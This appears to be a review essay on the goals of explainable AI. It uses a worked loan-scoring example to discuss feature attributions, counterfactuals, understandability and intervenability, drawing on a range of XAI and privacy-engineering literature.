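# The Purposes of AI Explanations and Their Effects on the People Who Receive Them

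## AI explanations, their recipients and the goals set for them

An AI explanation is information meant to help a person understand an AI system or one of its outputs. Examples include a letter telling a borrower why a scoring model rejected her application, a heat map over the pixels that drove an image classifier's label, and a document on how a model works in general. The person who receives an explanation is its recipient. Explainable AI (XAI) is the field that develops methods for producing explanations and studies their effects.

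Research on AI explanations revives earlier work on expert systems, the rule-based programs of a previous wave of AI. Some three decades after that work, Miller's *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2018) reviewed more than 250 publications from philosophy and psychology to see what they could offer the new research. Miller distinguishes three meanings of "explanation": the mental process of finding an event's causes and selecting some of them, the account that results, and the exchange in which one person passes that account to another. People usually mean the account when they say "an AI explanation", and it is what a designer can put in a letter or on a screen. Miller also reports that people rarely ask simply why something happened. They ask why it happened rather than something else, and they expect one or two causes, not all of them.

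*GFGE* (Zhong, 2026) finds that some authors treat interpretability as a precondition of explainability, some treat explainability as a precondition of interpretability, and others use the two words interchangeably. The distinction between local and global explanations is fairly stable, though. *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (Zhang, An and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 100 articles, defines an explanation as local if it concerns a single output (why did this applicant get this score?) and global if it concerns the whole model (how does the lender score applicants in general?).

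Whether an explanation makes anything clear depends on who receives it. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues, 2019), a survey of about 400 publications, defines explainability relative to an audience, as "the details and reasons a model gives" to make its functioning clear to that audience. *What Do We Want From Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)?* (Langer, Oster and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes five classes of people. For a bank's loan model, these would be the loan officer who consults it (a user), the data scientist who built it (a developer), the bank itself (a deployer), the financial supervisor (a regulator) and the loan applicant (an affected party). An affected party, or decision subject, is a person about whom someone makes an AI-assisted decision. One person can belong to several classes.

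Other lists group recipients differently. IEEE P7001, a transparency standard that *A Scoresheet for Explainable AI* (2025) summarizes, divides them into end users, the wider public and bystanders, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers and expert witnesses. A borrower who was refused a loan does not clearly fit any of these groups. The standard does show how much the groups' needs differ. An end user may want to ask "why did you do that?", while a certifier wants to know how the system was verified.

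### Three kinds of explanation and one refused loan

Suppose a lender scores applicants with this formula, in which income and debt are in thousands:

Score = 0.4 × income + 3 × years employed − 0.8 × debt

The lender approves anyone who scores at least 20. An applicant with an income of 40, three years in employment and a debt of 10 scores 16 + 9 − 8 = 17, so the lender refuses her. The average applicant has an income of 50, five years in employment and a debt of 8, and scores 28.6.

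A feature attribution gives each input a number for its share in the output. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced a widely used version, SHAP. It starts from the average prediction, which is the best guess about an applicant of whom one knows nothing. It then brings in the inputs one at a time and notes how far each moves the expected score. In a complicated model the size of the move depends on the order in which the inputs come in, so SHAP averages over all possible orders. For a linear formula with independent inputs the order makes no difference, and the attribution is simply the weight times the gap between the applicant's value and the average value. For income that is 0.4 × (40 − 50) = −4. Debt comes to −1.6 and years employed to −6. The three add up to −11.6, which is exactly the distance from 28.6 down to 17. (Income and years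 in work are seldom independent in real data, so a real lender's figures would take more care to compute.)

A counterfactual explanation states how the inputs would have had to differ for the output to change. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) also use a loan as an example. An applicant who earns £30,000 a year learns that she would have got the loan if she had earned £45,000. All other variables stay the same, and ideally the change is as small as possible. The applicant with 17 points is 3 points short. An extra 7.5 thousand of income, 3.75 thousand less debt, or one more year in work would each close the gap.

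| Input | Applicant | Average applicant | Attribution | Single change that brings approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income (thousands) | 40 | 50 | −4 | 7.5 more |
| Debt (thousands) | 10 | 8 | −1.6 | 3.75 less |
| Years employed | 3 | 5 | −6 | 1 more |

The last two columns rank the inputs differently because the attributions measure how far the applicant is from the average applicant, who scores 8.6 points above the bar, while the counterfactuals measure how far she is from the bar itself. Debt has the smallest attribution, yet paying off 3.75 thousand may well be easier for her than earning 7.5 thousand more. It is also unclear which change is the smallest, since years and money have no common unit. Wachter and colleagues leave the measure of distance open and suggest giving several counterfactuals, chosen with regard to what the person can change. A counterfactual can also combine changes.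 For example, 4 thousand more income and 1.75 thousand less debt would together add the 3 points she needs.

An inherently interpretable model needs neither device, at least in principle, because people can read the model itself. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) describes it as a model constrained in form so that it is useful to someone or respects what people know about the domain. For instance, it may have few inputs, or a score that can only rise as income rises. The lender's formula fits this description, and Lundberg and Lee write that the best explanation of a simple model is the model itself. However, Barredo Arrieta and colleagues point out that people who are not experts may still need added explanation of a linear formula. The lender may also keep the formula secret. Rudin counts proprietary models as black boxes, along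 with models too complicated to follow, so a formula with only three multiplications could still be a black box to the applicant.

Attributions and counterfactuals are exact here because the formula is simple. For a complicated model, a post-hoc explanation, which approximates the model after the fact, can be wrong. Rudin argues that it must be wrong to some extent, because an explanation that matched the model everywhere could replace it. Even an explanation that closely matches a model's outputs can misrepresent how the model produces them. Her example is COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use to predict reoffending. The news organization ProPublica approximated COMPAS's scores with a linear model that used race, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. But a tool that uses only age and criminal history could produce much the same scores, since both correlate with race.

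Rudin proposed using interpretable models instead, and denied that this usually reduces accuracy on structured data such as loan files. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues assumed a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. *Position* (Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues, 2026), which Rudin co-wrote, still prefers interpretable models but grants that nobody knows how to build large language models that way, so post-hoc methods are often the only option.

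### How the goals multiplied

Early statements of what explanations are for were short. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues quoted the program definition by David Gunning of DARPA, the US defense research agency, under which XAI should let people "understand, appropriately trust, and effectively manage" their artificial partners. They drew on the concepts of understanding and trust but did not discuss management. Wachter and colleagues took the perspective of the person whose data the system processes. They wanted explanations to help that person "*act* rather than merely understand", and they set three aims: to understand a decision, to have grounds for contesting it, and to learn what would bring a better result next time.

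By 2019 the literature had grown considerably, and Barredo Arrieta and colleagues drew nine goals for AI explanations from it and matched each to its main audience.

| Goal | What it asks for | Main audience |
|---|---|---|
| Trustworthiness | Confidence that the model will act as intended | Domain experts, users affected by decisions |
| Causality | Hints of cause and effect among the variables | Domain experts, managers, regulators |
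| Transferability | A grasp of the model's limits, so that people can reuse it elsewhere | Domain experts, data scientists |
| Informativeness | Information that relates the model's answer to the user's own decision | Everyone |
| Confidence | Evidence that the model is robust and stable | Domain experts, developers, managers, regulators |
| Fairness | A view of the relations behind a result, including bias | Users affected by decisions, regulators |
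| Accessibility | A way for non-experts to take part in improving the model | Product owners, managers, users affected by decisions |
| Interactivity | The ability to tweak the model and interact with it | Domain experts, users affected by decisions |
| Privacy awareness | Knowledge of what the model has captured and stored | Users affected by decisions, regulators |

Accountability, transparency and contestability are not among the nine. The survey treats transparency as a property of models that people can understand unaided, and accountability as a separate principle of responsible AI. Several authors call trust the primary aim of explanation, but Barredo Arrieta and colleagues cite only nine works for trustworthiness, compared with about a hundred for informativeness and one for privacy awareness. They found that "almost none of the papers reviewed completely agrees" on the goals an explainable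 model should meet.

Langer and colleagues searched more than 100 publications and compiled an even longer list of 29 things that people hope to get from XAI, from acceptance and accountability to usefulness and verification. Lay participants in the study behind *A cold, technical decision-maker* (2020) gave further reasons for wanting explanations: to catch errors (such as wrong data behind a poor credit score), prepare appeals, expose discrimination in hiring and learn how to raise their credit score. Some saw an explanation simply as a mark of respect.

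More recent work has not settled what goals explanations should serve. ISO, the international standards body, built its 2025 specification on explainability around stakeholders' "explainability objectives", as the ISO (2025) summary puts it, but researchers mostly leave the objectives vague. Moshkovitz and colleagues used a language model to review 617 explainability papers from the three main machine learning conferences of 2023 and 2024. About 77% proposed a new method, and only 11% contained any formal definition of what an explanation should achieve. The textbook chapter *Goals of Interpretability* likewise states that people who propose methods "rarely discuss what specific goals they serve". Its author includes himself in this criticism, having added the chapter only in the book's third edition.

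The long list of goals for AI explanations reflects real differences in what people want from them, but it causes problems when someone has to use it.

The designer of the lender's refusal letter has to choose which goals the explanation should serve. Attributions would show the applicant how she compares with others, and counterfactuals would show her what to change. Neither would help much with fairness, because a supervisor checking for bias needs the scores of many applicants. If the file is wrong and she has actually worked for four years, her true score is 20 and the lender should have approved her. To discover the error, she has to see the values the lender used. A letter that only advised her to reapply after another year of work would leave her waiting for experience she already has. All of these goals are legitimate, and an unordered list doesn't help the designer choose among them.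 The column of audiences helps only a little, because people affected by decisions, like the applicant, come under six of the nine goals.

It is also hard to tell whether an explanation has failed when nobody has said what it was for. Moshkovitz and colleagues asked 34 researchers and practitioners about a recent project, allowing them to name several goals. Twenty had wanted to understand patterns in data, twenty to raise trust, eighteen to debug a model, and three to comply with regulations. Users of feature attribution, the most popular family of methods, reported 16 techniques. Fifteen of the 34 did not know how to check the quality of their explanations. The sample is small and probably leans toward people who like these tools, which if anything makes that last figure more striking.

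A further problem for regulators is that the lists mix different kinds of items. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues use "confidence" to mean the robustness and stability of a model, while Langer and colleagues use it for a state of the user. A rule requiring confidence could therefore be met with either a more robust model or a more reassuring interface. Some items are also means to others. *Two Means to an End Goal* (2025), on AI in the public sector, argues that trustworthy systems have to be transparent, that transparency comes about through explanations to decision subjects, and that these explanations give people what they need to contest a decision through a redress mechanism. An agency working from a flat list could treat one well-written letter as achieving both transparency and trustworthiness, without checking whether the applicant has any means of redress. Some goals also conflict.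 Explanations can reveal that a model has stored private data, but Barredo Arrieta and colleagues warn that they can also leak that data to the wrong people.

Some papers give shorter lists of goals. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022) identifies two motivations for explanations in both philosophy and European legal texts: building trust and enabling recipients to act. It adds that both motivations seem to presuppose that the explanation is correct.

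Another proposal sorts the goals of explanation into understandability and intervenability. Understandability is the degree to which a system, with its explanation, lets a given recipient understand it. Intervenability is the degree to which a recipient can stop, correct, override, challenge or otherwise change a system's output, operation or use. Designers of automated systems already use the term. *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (Herrmann, 2026) applies it to systems whose interface lets people step in and temporarily change what an automated process does. The proposal places a goal such as trust or accountability in one group or the other according to whether the recipient should understand the system or be able to intervene. For the refused applicant, understandability concerns whether she can see how her income, debt and three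 years in work came to 17 points, and intervenability concerns whether she can get the refusal changed.

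## Understandability

Understandability is a property of a system and its explanation that depends on the recipient, while understanding is the state the recipient reaches when the explanation works. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues called understandability the most essential concept in explainable AI because they define both transparency and interpretability by what a human can understand.

Interpretability is harder to define. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues use the word for the ability to give meaning in terms a human can understand, and Rudin uses it for models that people can read directly. Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020) apply it to explanations in *What is Interpretability?* They argue that interpreting an explanation means turning it into one that is easier to understand, and that interpretability is the ability to do this. A clerk who rewrites the lender's formula as plain advice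 about debt and years in work has interpreted it. The formula was interpretable before the clerk rewrote it, but an applicant who received only the formula may not have understood it.

Buschmeier, Buhl and colleagues (2023), in *Forms of Understanding for XAI-Explanations*, distinguish subjective understanding (how well recipients think they have understood) from objective understanding (how well they actually have). For example, an applicant who worries about her debt may finish reading the letter satisfied that debt caused her rejection, although her short time in work has the largest attribution.

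Philosophers disagree about what understanding is. *A New Account of Pragmatic Understanding* (Stuart, 2025) distinguishes at least three kinds. Explanatory understanding is roughly grasping a correct explanation, objectual understanding is grasping how the elements of a whole domain fit together, and pragmatic understanding is being able to do something. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) 2.0* (2023), a manifesto on open problems in the field, reports no consensus on which philosophical view suits AI explanations.

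### Understanding as a set of abilities

Speith, Crook and colleagues (2024), in *Conceptualizing understanding in explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)*, leave that dispute open and ask which notion of understanding would be useful to people who build and test explanations. They set four criteria for such a notion. It should have support across the disciplines involved, so that lawyers and engineers mean the same thing by "understanding". It should be versatile, because a rejected job applicant, a hiring manager and a developer need to understand different things about the same system. Researchers should be able to measure it. And it should show how understanding contributes to goals such as fairness, since people usually want understanding for the sake of those goals.

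They argue that abilities meet all four. Philosophers already say that a person who understands why something happened can explain it in her own words and draw conclusions about similar cases, and educational psychologists judge what students understand by what the students can do. Speith and colleagues draw on such work to assemble six clusters of abilities, which apply to the refused loan as follows.

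| Ability | What the person can do | In the loan case | How researchers have tested it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognizing | Tell what an output refers to | Knows that 17 is a score and 20 the pass mark | Rarely, since most studies take it for granted |
| Assessing | Judge whether an output or a system is adequate | Would notice if the lender had counted too few years in work | Choosing among equally accurate classifiers that work in different ways |
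| Predicting | Anticipate the output for a given input | Foresees approval for an income of 50, two years in work and a debt of 5 | Working out a decision tree's answer for a new case |
| Intervening | Act on a system to reach a goal | Works back from 20 points to one more year in work | Finding which values to change so that a decision tree answers differently |
| Explaining | State the causes or workings behind an output | Shows how 16 + 9 − 8 came to 17 | Finding out why a classifier fails |
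| Designing | Specify the parts of a system that meets set requirements | Builds a scoring rule that is both accurate and fair | No known experiments |

Speith and colleagues draw the six abilities as a pyramid, with recognizing at the base, designing at the top, and intervening and explaining side by side below designing. The order is loose, since someone who can explain how a model arrived at a score may not know enough about lending to judge whether the score was appropriate. Designers also shouldn't always aim for the top. A manager who only has to follow a system's ranking can do so by recognizing what the ranks mean.

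Abilities have the advantage that an experimenter can observe them, unlike a mental state such as "grasping". She can give a participant a new application and ask whether the lender will approve it. Participants may pass without understanding, by parroting an explanation or guessing well. Speith and colleagues reply that parroting doesn't count as explaining, nor lucky guessing as predicting, and that a careful test can detect both by asking participants to reformulate the explanation or make predictions about a range of altered cases. Someone who flips a coin for each of ten applications has one chance in 1,024 of getting them all right, but if the lender refuses nine in ten, someone who always answers "refused" will look well informed. Speith and colleagues also reject self-reports as a measure, because they cannot separate the abilities from a mere sense of understanding.

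Krishnan, a critic of this account, wrote in 2020 that abilities are more plausibly a result of interpretability than what constitutes it. The same could be true of understanding. An applicant might understand her refusal well but fail the explaining test because she is bad at putting things into words. Speith and colleagues concede that abilities may not capture the whole concept, and claim only that they capture enough of it to be useful. Krishnan also proposes, more radically, that we stop trying to characterize understanding and pursue goals such as fairness directly.

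Speith and colleagues give the example of an AI system that ranks job applicants for a company, which rejects one of them, April. To find out whether the decision was fair, April has to assess how much protected attributes such as gender influenced it. Sam, an outside auditor, has to assess statistical properties of the system's behavior as a whole and predict that it will keep meeting the chosen standard of fairness. If the system turns out to be unfair, a developer has to be able to change it. All three are concerned with fairness, but an explanation that serves April may be useless to Sam, and a designer can't tell from the word "fairness" alone what to give either of them.

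Leue, Bairy and Schwammberger (2026) have since applied the account to requirements engineering, the part of software development that settles what a system must do. In *In Terms of Explainability*, they propose common definitions for self-explainable systems, which produce explanations of themselves. They define understandability as the ability of a system to make a human understand its behavior and reasoning. To define "understand", they add a condition based on the work of Speith and colleagues, that a person understands the thing explained if and only if she has one or several understanding-related abilities. The two abilities they pick out are comprehending how an explanation presents its information, which they class as recognizing, and interpreting its content, which they place somewhere between assessing and designing. They then derive requirements for both presentation and content,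 which the system should adapt to the recipient. Their running example is a smart coffee machine. A customer whose coffee never came may only need to read that the machine was cleaning itself, while a maintenance worker will want more detail.

However, the "if and only if" is stricter than the account supports. Speith and colleagues say that a person who understands *typically* has one or several of the abilities, and that more of an ability goes with more understanding. If any one ability were enough, an applicant who merely recognizes that 17 is less than 20 would already understand her refusal. A usable requirement would have to specify which ability the recipient needs. Leue and colleagues partly do this by asking that a good explanation measurably help its recipient.

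### From reading an explanation to understanding it

*See What I Mean?* (Labarta, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) offers a model of how a recipient acquires these abilities, which a designer can use to consider where the recipient might get stuck. The model, called CUE (Cognitive Understanding of Explanations), has three stages: perception, comprehension and interpretation. Each stage depends on a property of the explanation.

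Suppose the lender's letter shows the applicant's attributions as three horizontal bars. She first has to see them. Legibility is how clearly she can perceive the parts of the explanation, and it depends on things like contrast and spacing, so pale yellow bars on white paper would be hard to see. Next she has to turn what she sees into a mental picture of three bars pointing left, the longest of them for years in work. Readability is how easily she can do this. Labarta and colleagues contrast a decision tree of at most five layers with one of more than 20 nested branches, which would overwhelm most people even if it were printed clearly. Finally, she has to connect the picture to the model and reason about why it refused her. Interpretability, in this sense, is how well the explanation supports that reasoning. She can reason from a statement that her income fell $5,000 short of a threshold,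 but not from "Model output reflects input patterns." If all three stages succeed, she ends up with a coherent mental model of how the system behaves.

Three things influence how a rejected loan applicant understands an explanation: the form in which it is displayed, her goals, and her prior knowledge. Her goals direct her attention. Someone who wants to know why the lender refused her will look at different parts of the letter from someone planning to reapply, and a reader in a hurry will look at less of it. If she knows how to read charts, she knows that a bar to the left of zero means a lower score. If she also knows the domain, including the explanation method, she knows that the bars compare her with the average applicant. Without that domain knowledge, she could see and read the chart correctly and still conclude that she has 11.6 points to make up, when 3 would be enough.

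Understandability is simpler to define relative to the recipient than as an inherent property of the explanation. The same bar chart can then be highly understandable to the loan officer and barely understandable to the applicant. Labarta and colleagues call understandability inherent, but they also say that the recipient's knowledge influences it.

The experiment by Labarta and colleagues gives the model only modest support. They showed 455 people 16 images each, with heat maps of the regions that had driven a classifier's label, and varied the color scheme. Participants judged whether the label was correct and rated their confidence, effort and efficiency. The 78 who reported a visual impairment found the task more effortful and felt less confident, even with a color scheme designed for people with color vision deficiency. Labarta and colleagues took this as evidence that poor legibility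 causes problems at later stages. But accuracy was 51.4% overall, close to chance, and did not differ significantly between people with and without an impairment. With accuracy that low, the scores can't show whether poor legibility makes interpretation worse. The other measures were self-reports, and a confidence rating is a doubtful measure of comprehension. Labarta and colleagues also acknowledge that the model assumes people have stable goals and go through the stages in order, while real readers go back and forth or guess.

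### Predicting a model and understanding it

A broker who has sent the lender hundreds of applications can almost always tell which ones will succeed, though he has never seen the formula. An analyst who works there can explain why the formula is built the way it is. Income counts in an applicant's favor because repayments come out of it, debt counts against her because other creditors have a claim on the same money, and years in work are used to estimate the risk that she will lose her job.

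In *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019), the philosopher Páez distinguishes functional from objectual understanding. The broker has functional understanding because he knows what the model is for and which inputs go with which decisions. Páez compares relying only on this to trusting "a reliable oracle". Objectual understanding requires knowing how the parts of the model depend on one another, and he argues that understanding a single decision is a local version of it. His analogy is a person who has heard that greenhouse gases warm the earth but knows nothing else about the climate. This person knows why the earth is warming but couldn't say what a massive volcanic eruption would do to temperatures.

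He wants more than functional understanding partly because the world can drift away from the data on which a model was built. Suppose that in a recession firms start to dismiss their longest-serving staff first. The lender's formula stays the same, so the broker predicts its decisions as well as before, but he can't tell that the lender now approves the wrong people. The analyst can, because she knows what years in work were supposed to indicate. In the terms of Speith and colleagues, the broker can predict, and the analyst can explain and assess. If she has forgotten the exact weights, he will predict better than she does, so a test of prediction alone would rank him above her, which is the wrong order for anyone who cares whether the decisions are good.

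The example also shows that the distinction overlooks the difference between knowing how a rule works and knowing the reasons for it. A third person who had only the formula could answer every what-if question about the score exactly, so it is hard to see how Páez could deny her objectual understanding of the model. Yet she couldn't say why a year in work is worth three points, and an applicant who thinks the rule unjust needs to know such reasons. Speith and colleagues similarly observe that April may need a justification of the company's criteria as well as a list of them.

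Páez doubts that the broker could get further by experimenting. He grants that tinkering with a system is a way to begin understanding it, but thinks that a person who only varies the inputs and watches the decisions ends up with generalizations that have a very weak basis. Buschmeier and colleagues are more hopeful. They imagine a bank client who asks a loan system what-if questions, discovers that small changes to several inputs may work better than one large change, and gradually becomes able to predict the system's decisions. How much the broker could learn this way depends largely on the model. If he knew that the lender adds up weighted inputs, and could see the scores, he could work out the whole formula from four trial applications. A neural network with millions of weights, the kind of model Páez has in mind, would be harder to work out.

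Páez (2024) has since given use a larger role. In *Axe the X in XAI*, he proposes the label "understandable AI" and describes understanding a machine learning system as success in using it and in drawing correct inferences from it. The broker does better by that standard, at least when the inferences are about what the lender will decide.

### Useful falsehoods and truths nobody can follow

An explanation can be false in detail and still improve a recipient's predictions. Dividing the lender's formula by 0.4 gives an equivalent rule in which income, plus 7.5 for each year in work, minus twice the debt, must be at least 50. Suppose the letter rounds 7.5 up to 8 for simplicity. The applicant gets 40 + 24 − 20 = 44 and correctly concludes that the lender will refuse her. The rounded rule gives the wrong answer only for people near the line. For example, someone with an income of 30, ten years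 in work and a debt of 29 scores 52 under the rounded rule but 47 under the exact one, and is refused.

Páez defends falsehoods of this sort. A subway map distorts distances so that passengers can find their way, and an engineer who explains a bridge's collapse with Newtonian physics has surely understood something, although the theory is strictly false. He adds that a simplified model must be as faithful as possible to the original, with its limits fully disclosed. Leue and colleagues are stricter, and their final definition of an explanation requires "provably correct information", which the rounded rule is not. The explanation could satisfy both sides by adding that the rule is approximate and overstates readers' totals by 500 for each year in work.

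Leaving out that sentence would hurt the applicant as soon as she used the rule for anything besides prediction. From a total of 44, she would infer that she needs 6 thousand more income to get the loan, but she needs 7.5 thousand. With an income of 46 she scores 19.4, and the lender refuses her again. Someone who wants to change a decision with as little effort as possible aims for the line between refusal and approval, where small errors matter most. So whether a simplification is accurate enough depends on the ability it is meant to support, and one that passes a prediction test can still be bad advice.

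An explanation can be accurate but too complex for the recipient to follow. Erasmus and colleagues discuss an 18-layer neural network that classifies breast tissue in mammograms. One could explain any of its classifications by listing every weight in the network and every number in the image, then deducing the output from them. Nobody could hold all of this in mind, but Erasmus and colleagues argue that it is still an explanation, because complexity doesn't make a deduction less valid. Complexity can, however, prevent understanding, which depends partly on the person. Páez denies that a network's weights and structure explain a particular decision at all. On either view, the patient has received something true but understands no more than before, so the system with this explanation has low understandability for her.

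Even a short explanation can fail in this way. Buschmeier and colleagues point out that a bank client has to know how to read a counterfactual explanation, and how to use it systematically, before it can help her. When an explanation is too hard to understand, Erasmus and colleagues propose interpreting it, for example by restricting it to one case or by replacing the network with a simpler function that gives similar outputs. The simpler function is an approximation, though, so it has the same problem as the rounded rule.

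### Abilities that look like interventions

Speith and colleagues include intervening among their six abilities, which fits poorly with a proposal to put understandability and intervenability in separate groups. Buschmeier and colleagues also connect understanding to action, dividing it into comprehension (knowing that something is so) and enabledness (knowing how to do something). Each can be shallow or deep, and a person needs a fair amount of both to have agency. They find the two hard to separate cleanly, because comprehension can be observed only through what people are able to do. Páez likewise treats the ability to manipulate a system into a desired state as a sign of understanding it.

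So there is an overlap, but it is narrower than the shared word suggests. In the decision-tree experiment that Speith and colleagues cite as a test of intervening, participants had to identify the values that would alter a classification, but they did not have to alter anything in the world. They showed that they knew how to intervene, and an explanation can provide that knowledge. Intervening usually requires more than this knowledge. April can improve her application because the company lets her apply again, and a developer can change the inner workings of the ranking system because he has access to it as well as the skill.

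Understanding a decision is separate from having the power to change it. If the applicant's file leaves out a year of work, she may know exactly which entry is wrong and what her score should have been, but the refusal stands if the lender has no procedure for corrections. A loan officer with the authority to override the score could approve her without knowing how the formula works. She can learn from the letter which number to dispute and where to write, but someone at the lender still has to be willing, or obliged, to act on what she sends.

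## Intervenability

The word "intervenability" comes from privacy engineering, the practice of building privacy requirements into the design of computer systems. Security engineers had long aimed to protect the confidentiality, integrity and availability of data. *Privacy Protection Goals and Their Implications for eID Systems* (Zwingelberg and Hansen, 2012) describes unlinkability, transparency and intervenability as "recently developed" privacy goals that complement these security goals.

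*Protection Goals for Privacy Engineering* (Hansen, Jensen and Rost, 2015) defines unlinkability, transparency and intervenability. Data is unlinkable if nobody can connect it across contexts that serve different purposes, such as a loan file and a medical record. Data processing is transparent if people can understand and reconstruct it at any time, together with its legal and organizational setting. It has intervenability if "intervention is possible concerning all ongoing or planned privacy-relevant data processing". Privacy engineers thus distinguish knowing about a process from being able to change it, much as the proposal about AI explanations does. But they treat both as properties of how an organization handles data, and an explanation is only one way to achieve them. An organization can also achieve transparency with logs, and intervenability with help desks, stop buttons and a manual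 override for automated decisions.

More intervenability isn't always better. Hansen and colleagues place it opposite integrity, which at its extreme allows no changes to the data or the process. If applicants could edit their own loan files, some would add years of work they never did, but if nobody could edit the files, missing years would stay missing. A lender therefore has to decide who may change what. *The Art of Intervenability for Privacy Engineering* (Hansen, 2015) breaks the concept down into who can intervene, where, when and how. Hansen also suggests that researchers have neglected intervenability because it is hard to formalize and measure, it needs a running system with clear responsibilities, and the IT system alone often can't provide it.

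Germany's data protection authorities tied intervenability to legal rights. DSK's *The Standard Data Protection Model* (2016), a text from their joint conference, requires an organization to be able to step in at every stage of processing, so that people can effectively exercise their rights to have data about them corrected, blocked or erased. When an applicant exercises the right to a correction, for example, the lender's staff must be able to make it. Under DSK's *Orientierungshilfe zu empfohlenen technischen und organisatorischen Maßnahmen* (2025), which applies the goal to AI, a person can demand the correction of a false output about her as well as of false training data. Erasure is harder because a model may retain what it learned from her data. The developer then usually has to train a new model, or make the old one unlearn the data and prove that this worked. A filter that keeps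 the data out of the model's outputs doesn't count as erasure.

### Temporary changes to an automated process

Herrmann, who writes about interface design, uses "intervention" more narrowly, for temporary changes after which the automation takes over again, either at a certain time or after a certain event. In one of his main examples, a driver who parks by hand corrects the car every 100 to 500 milliseconds, whereas with automatic parking she only picks the space and starts the process. If she sees a group of small children coming, she can pause the car until they have passed. If the car is about to roll onto the unprotected soil around a tree, she can take the wheel or tell the system to change direction earlier just this once. Herrmann even considers having her stand in front of the tree so that the sensors detect an obstacle sooner.

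He distinguishes six levels of intervention, which apply to continuous processes such as driving and to single decisions such as a warehouse order. The last column of the table extends them to a loan officer handling the refused application.

| Level | What the user does | One of Herrmann's examples | In the loan case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pauses the process or rejects its output for now | Delaying an order of goods until a storm has passed | Holds the refusal until the employer confirms her dates |
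| 2 | Takes over, or changes one decision | Driving past a construction site by hand | Approves her despite the 17 points |
| 3 | Changes data, thresholds or rules for the present case | Lowering the car's speed through a scenic landscape | Corrects three years in work to four |
| 4 | Makes such changes to explore their effects | Having a route planner avoid a road to see whether the trip gets faster | Tries out four years to see whether the score reaches 20 |
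| 5 | Makes changes for a future period or type of case | Reducing garden watering for some days | Reviews by hand, for a month, all applicants whose employer sent faulty records |
| 6 | Influences several connected processes or cases | Delaying several appliances in a smart home until the sun is back | Reassesses her and a co-borrower together, because one debt counts in both files |

The change to the system has to be temporary, but its effects can last. If a loan officer overrides the formula's refusal, the applicant keeps her loan, and the formula stays the same for the next applicant.

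Interventions at higher levels take more mental effort, which for Herrmann depends mainly on how much planning they require. He derived the levels from a psychological theory of how people regulate their actions and did not test them. A higher level doesn't mean that an intervention achieves more. For example, a simple override at Level 2 gets the applicant her loan, while a trial run at Level 4 may not change the decision.

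Trial runs also help people understand an AI system. Herrmann gives the example of a pump in an industrial plant. An AI system detects fluctuations in pressure and warns that the pump needs replacing. The operator has a spare ready, so she ignores the warning to see whether the old pump lasts a while longer. She could also raise the threshold for warnings, then check whether the system would still have warned about past cases in which a pump really was failing. She learns how reliable the system is and how much fluctuation a pump can withstand. One surviving pump is weak evidence, though, because a warning can be right about the risk even if nothing breaks. Similarly, a lender that wants to know whether the applicants it refuses would have repaid has to approve some of them.

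Herrmann also holds that intervention depends on explanation, because people can intervene only if they can tell whether an intervention is possible and useful, where to apply it and what effect it will have. He considers the objection that nobody needs to know how automatic parking works to take the wheel. He answers that the driver should know whether the system cannot recognize the soil around a tree or just has a dirty camera.

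People need an explanation for some interventions but not for others. To stop the car, the driver only has to see the tree and know where the button is. She needs an explanation to change the distance at which the car turns, or to decide whether cleaning the camera would solve the problem for good. The more specific the change, the more she has to know about the system. Hansen takes a similar position on privacy. Ideally, intervenability rests on sufficient transparency, and at the very least people need to know what options they have. But a lack of transparency can itself be a reason to intervene. An applicant who is refused without reasons, for example, can complain about not being given any.

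### Stopping, steering and reconfiguring

An emergency stop ends a process, and somebody then has to restart it. When restarting is costly, people hesitate to press the stop and may let a process run even though they can see it going wrong. Herrmann describes brake assistants in trucks, which can brake unnecessarily when a car joins the highway close in front. Some drivers switch the assistant off in such places and forget to switch it back on, which increases the risk of a serious collision. An intervention button would instead suspend the assistant for a preset time, after which it would switch itself back on and signal that it had done so.

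In the opposite case, continuous control, the user steers the system the whole time. Herrmann thinks this defeats the purpose of automation and becomes impossible once one person is responsible for many automated processes. If users constantly have to correct a system, its owner should replace or reconfigure it.

Reconfiguration changes the system permanently. Herrmann's example is an office coffee machine with a knob for extra water. Turning the knob is an intervention if it affects only one cup and the next person gets the usual coffee. If the setting stays, the next person gets weak coffee without knowing why. But when almost everyone turns the knob, somebody should change the preset amount. Similarly, one override of a refusal may only show that one file was wrong. If loan officers keep overriding refusals of people with three years in work, the lender should reconsider how much weight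 the formula gives each year of work. Herrmann therefore wants organizations to record interventions, ideally with reasons.

These boundaries are useful for designing an interface but too narrow for the goals of AI explanations. They exclude a regulator who forces the lender to change its formula for everyone, because that reconfigures the system, and an applicant who disputes her refusal, because she never uses the interface. Both can change what the system does to people, and the broader sense of intervenability covers them. It includes contestability, a decision subject's ability to challenge a decision. Herrmann's discussion sometimes goes further than his definition. He argues that if a system for flagging social fraud repeatedly and wrongly suspects people with dual citizenship, correcting single cases is not enough.

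### Measuring what a correction achieves

*Beyond Concept Bottleneck Models* (Laguna, Marcinkevičs et al., 2024) defines a formal measure for one kind of intervention, both for ordinary neural networks and for concept bottleneck models. A concept bottleneck model first estimates features that people can recognize, called concepts, and then predicts the answer from those concepts alone. A model for chest X-rays might estimate whether there is a fracture, or fluid in the lungs, before it classifies the image as normal or abnormal. A doctor who sees a fracture that the model missed can edit that concept and get a new prediction.

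Laguna and colleagues define intervenability as the expected loss before the edit minus the expected loss after it:

Intervenability = E[ L(ŷ, y) − L(ŷ′, y) ]

Here y is the correct answer, ŷ is the model's original prediction, ŷ′ is its prediction after the edit, and L is the loss, which is higher for worse predictions. E is the average over cases and users' edits. A positive result means that edits improve the predictions on average.

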